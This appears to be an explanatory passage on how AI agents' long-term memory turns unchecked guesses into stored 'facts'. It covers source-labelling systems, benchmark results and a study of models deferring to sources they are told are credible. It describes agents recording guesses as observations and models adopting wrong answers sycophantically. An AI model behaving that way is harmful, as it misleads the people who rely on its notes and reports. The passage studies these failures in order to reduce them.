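An agent's most direct remedy is to check a claim before saving it. In the server example, one command would have returned version 3.9. The result can also go out of date, because somebody may upgrade the server the next day, so the agent should check again before an important action.

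An agent can't quickly check some claims, such as a guess about why a customer cancelled an order, but it can still save them with a source label. For the server, it could write "Version 4.2. Source: own guess from examples in the manual. Status: not checked."

Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Provenance-Role Collapse in Long-Term Agents via Typed Memory Representation*, built a system called MEMIR that makes part of this labelling compulsory. It applies the source monitoring framework to notes by storing three kinds of item separately: exact passages from past conversations, cues such as names and times that help with searching, and claims. Only claims can count as facts. If $S$ is the set of stored passages and $\text{sup}(x)$ is the set of passages that support a claim or cue $x$, the rule is

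$\emptyset \ne \text{sup}(x) \subseteq S$

Every claim must point to at least one exact passage. When the agent later searches its memory, a matching passage or cue leads to its linked claims, and the program discards matches that have no claim. The model that answers the question receives each selected claim with its evidence and is instructed to report insufficient evidence if the claims don't answer the question.

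What this rule would do to the guess about version 4.2 depends on which passages count as evidence. There are three possibilities:

- If the agent's own words count, the claim can point to the sentence in which it wrote "probably 4.2". The claim passes, but a later session sees the "probably" beside it.
- If only observations count, and the model links evidence correctly, nothing supports the claim and the system can't store it as fact.
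- If the model links the claim to the manual's examples, the claim passes with evidence that has nothing to do with this server.

The third outcome is possible because the rule requires a link, and a language model decides what to link.

Jin and colleagues tested MEMIR on BEAM-100K, a benchmark of 400 questions about 20 conversations, each about 100,000 tokens long. All systems in the table used GPT-4.1-mini, and another model graded the answers out of 100.

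| Kind of question | MEMIR | Best other system |
|---|---|---|
| Declining to answer when the history has no answer | 37.5 | 25.0 |
| Resolving contradictions | 32.3 | 20.6 |
| Using updated facts | 58.4 | 55.0 |
| Finding specific information | 69.8 | 63.5 |
| Average of all ten kinds | 48.3 | 40.7 |

The improvement on unanswerable questions is the most relevant to invented facts, but a score of 37.5 still leaves many failures. With the smaller model Qwen3-14B, that score was 15.0. On a second benchmark, LoCoMo, MEMIR did best on most measures, but the grading model scored it below some other systems on questions that required combining several facts.

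To find out which parts mattered, the team removed four of them one at a time: the claims, the cues, the step that leads from search results to claims, and the bundles that keep claims with their evidence. They report that without claims, the answering model had to infer facts from the passages the search returned. Without the step from search results to claims, passages could reach the model as facts even if no claim supported them. Performance on LoCoMo peaked at about 12 claims per group of conversation turns and fell when more were written.

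These benchmarks score answers, so they don't directly measure false beliefs. An agent can answer every test question correctly while its notes contain a false claim that no question covers. It can also answer wrongly because it failed to find a true note. A direct test would plant guesses in the transcripts, count how many appeared in the notes as facts, and record how often the agent acted on those claims.

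### Other systems that keep the source

*Agent Zero Memory* (Zhu and Wu, 2026) describes a commercial system that records where each item came from, when it was created and where its evidence is. One of the five possible origins is inference, which would be the right label for the guess about the server. When the agent answers a question, it may cite only items it has opened, and it should decline if they don't support an answer.

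Software can prevent an agent from citing a note it never opened, but a model still has to judge whether the note supports the answer. Zhu and Wu, who work for the company behind the system, therefore go too far when they argue that this rule makes fabrication structurally impossible. The system scored 95.6 percent on LongMemEval, 0.73 points above the best earlier result they list. That small lead doesn't show how much the labels helped, because the system also differs from its competitors in how it stores and searches notes.

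Their comparison of memory systems also describes what happens to an old value when a new one arrives.

| System | Treatment of the old value | Can someone trace a fact to its source? |
|---|---|---|
| Mem0 | Overwrites or deletes it | Not after an update |
| Memobase | Overwrites it | No, it deletes the original messages |
| Mastra | Deletes it when condensing notes | Not after condensing |
| Zep | Keeps it, marked as no longer valid | Yes |
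| Agent Zero Memory | Keeps it | Yes |

In the first three systems, a later guess could therefore erase a correct value. The other two would keep both values, so a person could find out what happened.

Keeping this information takes extra resources. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that writing several kinds of item requires more computation. Zhu and Wu cite a measurement that Zep used more than 600,000 tokens to store a single LoCoMo conversation. That figure comes from the paper that introduced Mem0, a competing system.

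### How a stated source affects a model

A source label helps only if the model reading it takes it into account. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026) tests this with GPT-5.6 Terra, GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5. The researchers took multiple-choice questions that a model had answered correctly and added a sentence supporting a plausible wrong answer. In one experiment, the sentence came from a source that was supposedly right 20, 50 or 90 percent of the time. The models adopted the wrong answer more often as the source's stated accuracy rose.

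The models also followed experts and reference works far more often than an unsupported claim by the user, and followed the user more often than an unnamed third party. When the user and a credible source supported different wrong answers, models that changed their answer sided with the source more often than with the user.

Results from a lookup tool were particularly persuasive. Notes also usually reach the agent as tool results, so its own guess may look like something a tool found. The team didn't test saved notes, and a tool presented as looking up the answer is probably more persuasive than one that opens a file. Still, a clear label such as "own guess, not checked" could counteract that impression.

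Telling a model to be sceptical of everything is a poor substitute for labels. Shapira and colleagues also tested a mix of suggestions, half of which would correct a wrong answer and half of which would replace a right answer with a wrong one. A model that could tell good suggestions from bad ones would have adopted about half. Claude Opus 5 adopted 21 percent of suggestions from users and 27 percent from credible sources, while Claude Sonnet 5 adopted 78 and 98 percent. Prompts that made models follow users less often also made them follow credible sources less often, and the two reductions had a correlation of 0.87. A sceptical persona might therefore lead an agent to reject true notes as well as false ones.

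In two small open-weight models, the team found that deferring to users and accepting corrections from reliable sources have a partly shared cause. When the team zeroed 1,000 weights that supported deference to users, the models also accepted fewer corrections from reliable sources. Their general abilities hardly changed.

### False claims with genuine citations

Because models give more weight to credible sources, a misleading label can be worse than none. Suppose the agent saves "Server runs version 4.2 (manual, page 12)". Page 12 of the manual does contain the number 4.2, but only in an example, and the server actually runs a different version.

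In their survey of agent traces, Wang and colleagues use the term "attributable hallucination" for a claim that is derived from a source but not supported by it. Confirming that the source exists is not enough to detect one, as the table shows for this note.

| Question | Who or what can answer it | Result for the note |
|---|---|---|
| Does the cited page exist? | A simple program | Yes |
| Does it contain "4.2"? | A simple program | Yes |
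| Does it say that this server runs 4.2? | A person or a capable model | No |
| Does the server run 4.2? | A command on the server | No |

Only the last question settles whether the claim is true. If the manual were written for this server but out of date, the note would pass the first three checks and still be wrong.

Labels can also be wrong, lost or altered. A model that writes its own labels may record a guess as an observation, so it is safer for the program running the agent to record which text came from a tool and which from the model. A later rewrite can drop the label, or someone with access to the files can change it. Wang and colleagues found few systems that report protection against such changes. None of the benchmarks in their catalogue tests the complete chain of records from a source to an agent's final action.

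### Correcting and deleting notes

When somebody discovers that a note is false, they can add a correction or delete the note. A correction such as "The server does not run version 4.2" leaves the false number in the context window. Some models do worse after reading a failed solution even when told that it is wrong, so a correction may not remove all of the false claim's influence. The cause would differ from the one in people, who have to retrieve the correction from memory, because the model has it in context.

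Unlike a person's memory, an agent's note can be deleted. Deleting the only copy of "4.2" removes it completely, as long as nothing else the agent reads depends on it and no developer has already trained the model on the note.

It is hard to find everything that depends on the note. A search for "4.2" would find exact copies but miss a conclusion the agent might have drawn from the version number, such as "The server supports the new login system". It would also miss a scheduled job that installs the wrong update. A background process that writes notes from past sessions could also find the guess in an old transcript and save it again.

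Source labels make this search easier if each note records which earlier notes it relies on. After deleting the guess, a program could delete every note that relied on it and has no independent evidence, then repeat the process for notes that relied on those. The program would miss any conclusion whose reliance on a deleted note was not recorded.

Deleting the guess also leaves the agent without a version number, and it might read the same manual and guess 4.2 again. A better fix is to replace the note with the result of a check, such as "Server runs version 3.9. Source: command on the server. Checked today." People, too, give up a false explanation more readily when they receive another in its place. A developer who wants a record of the mistake can keep the old note in an archive that people can read but the agent doesn't load.
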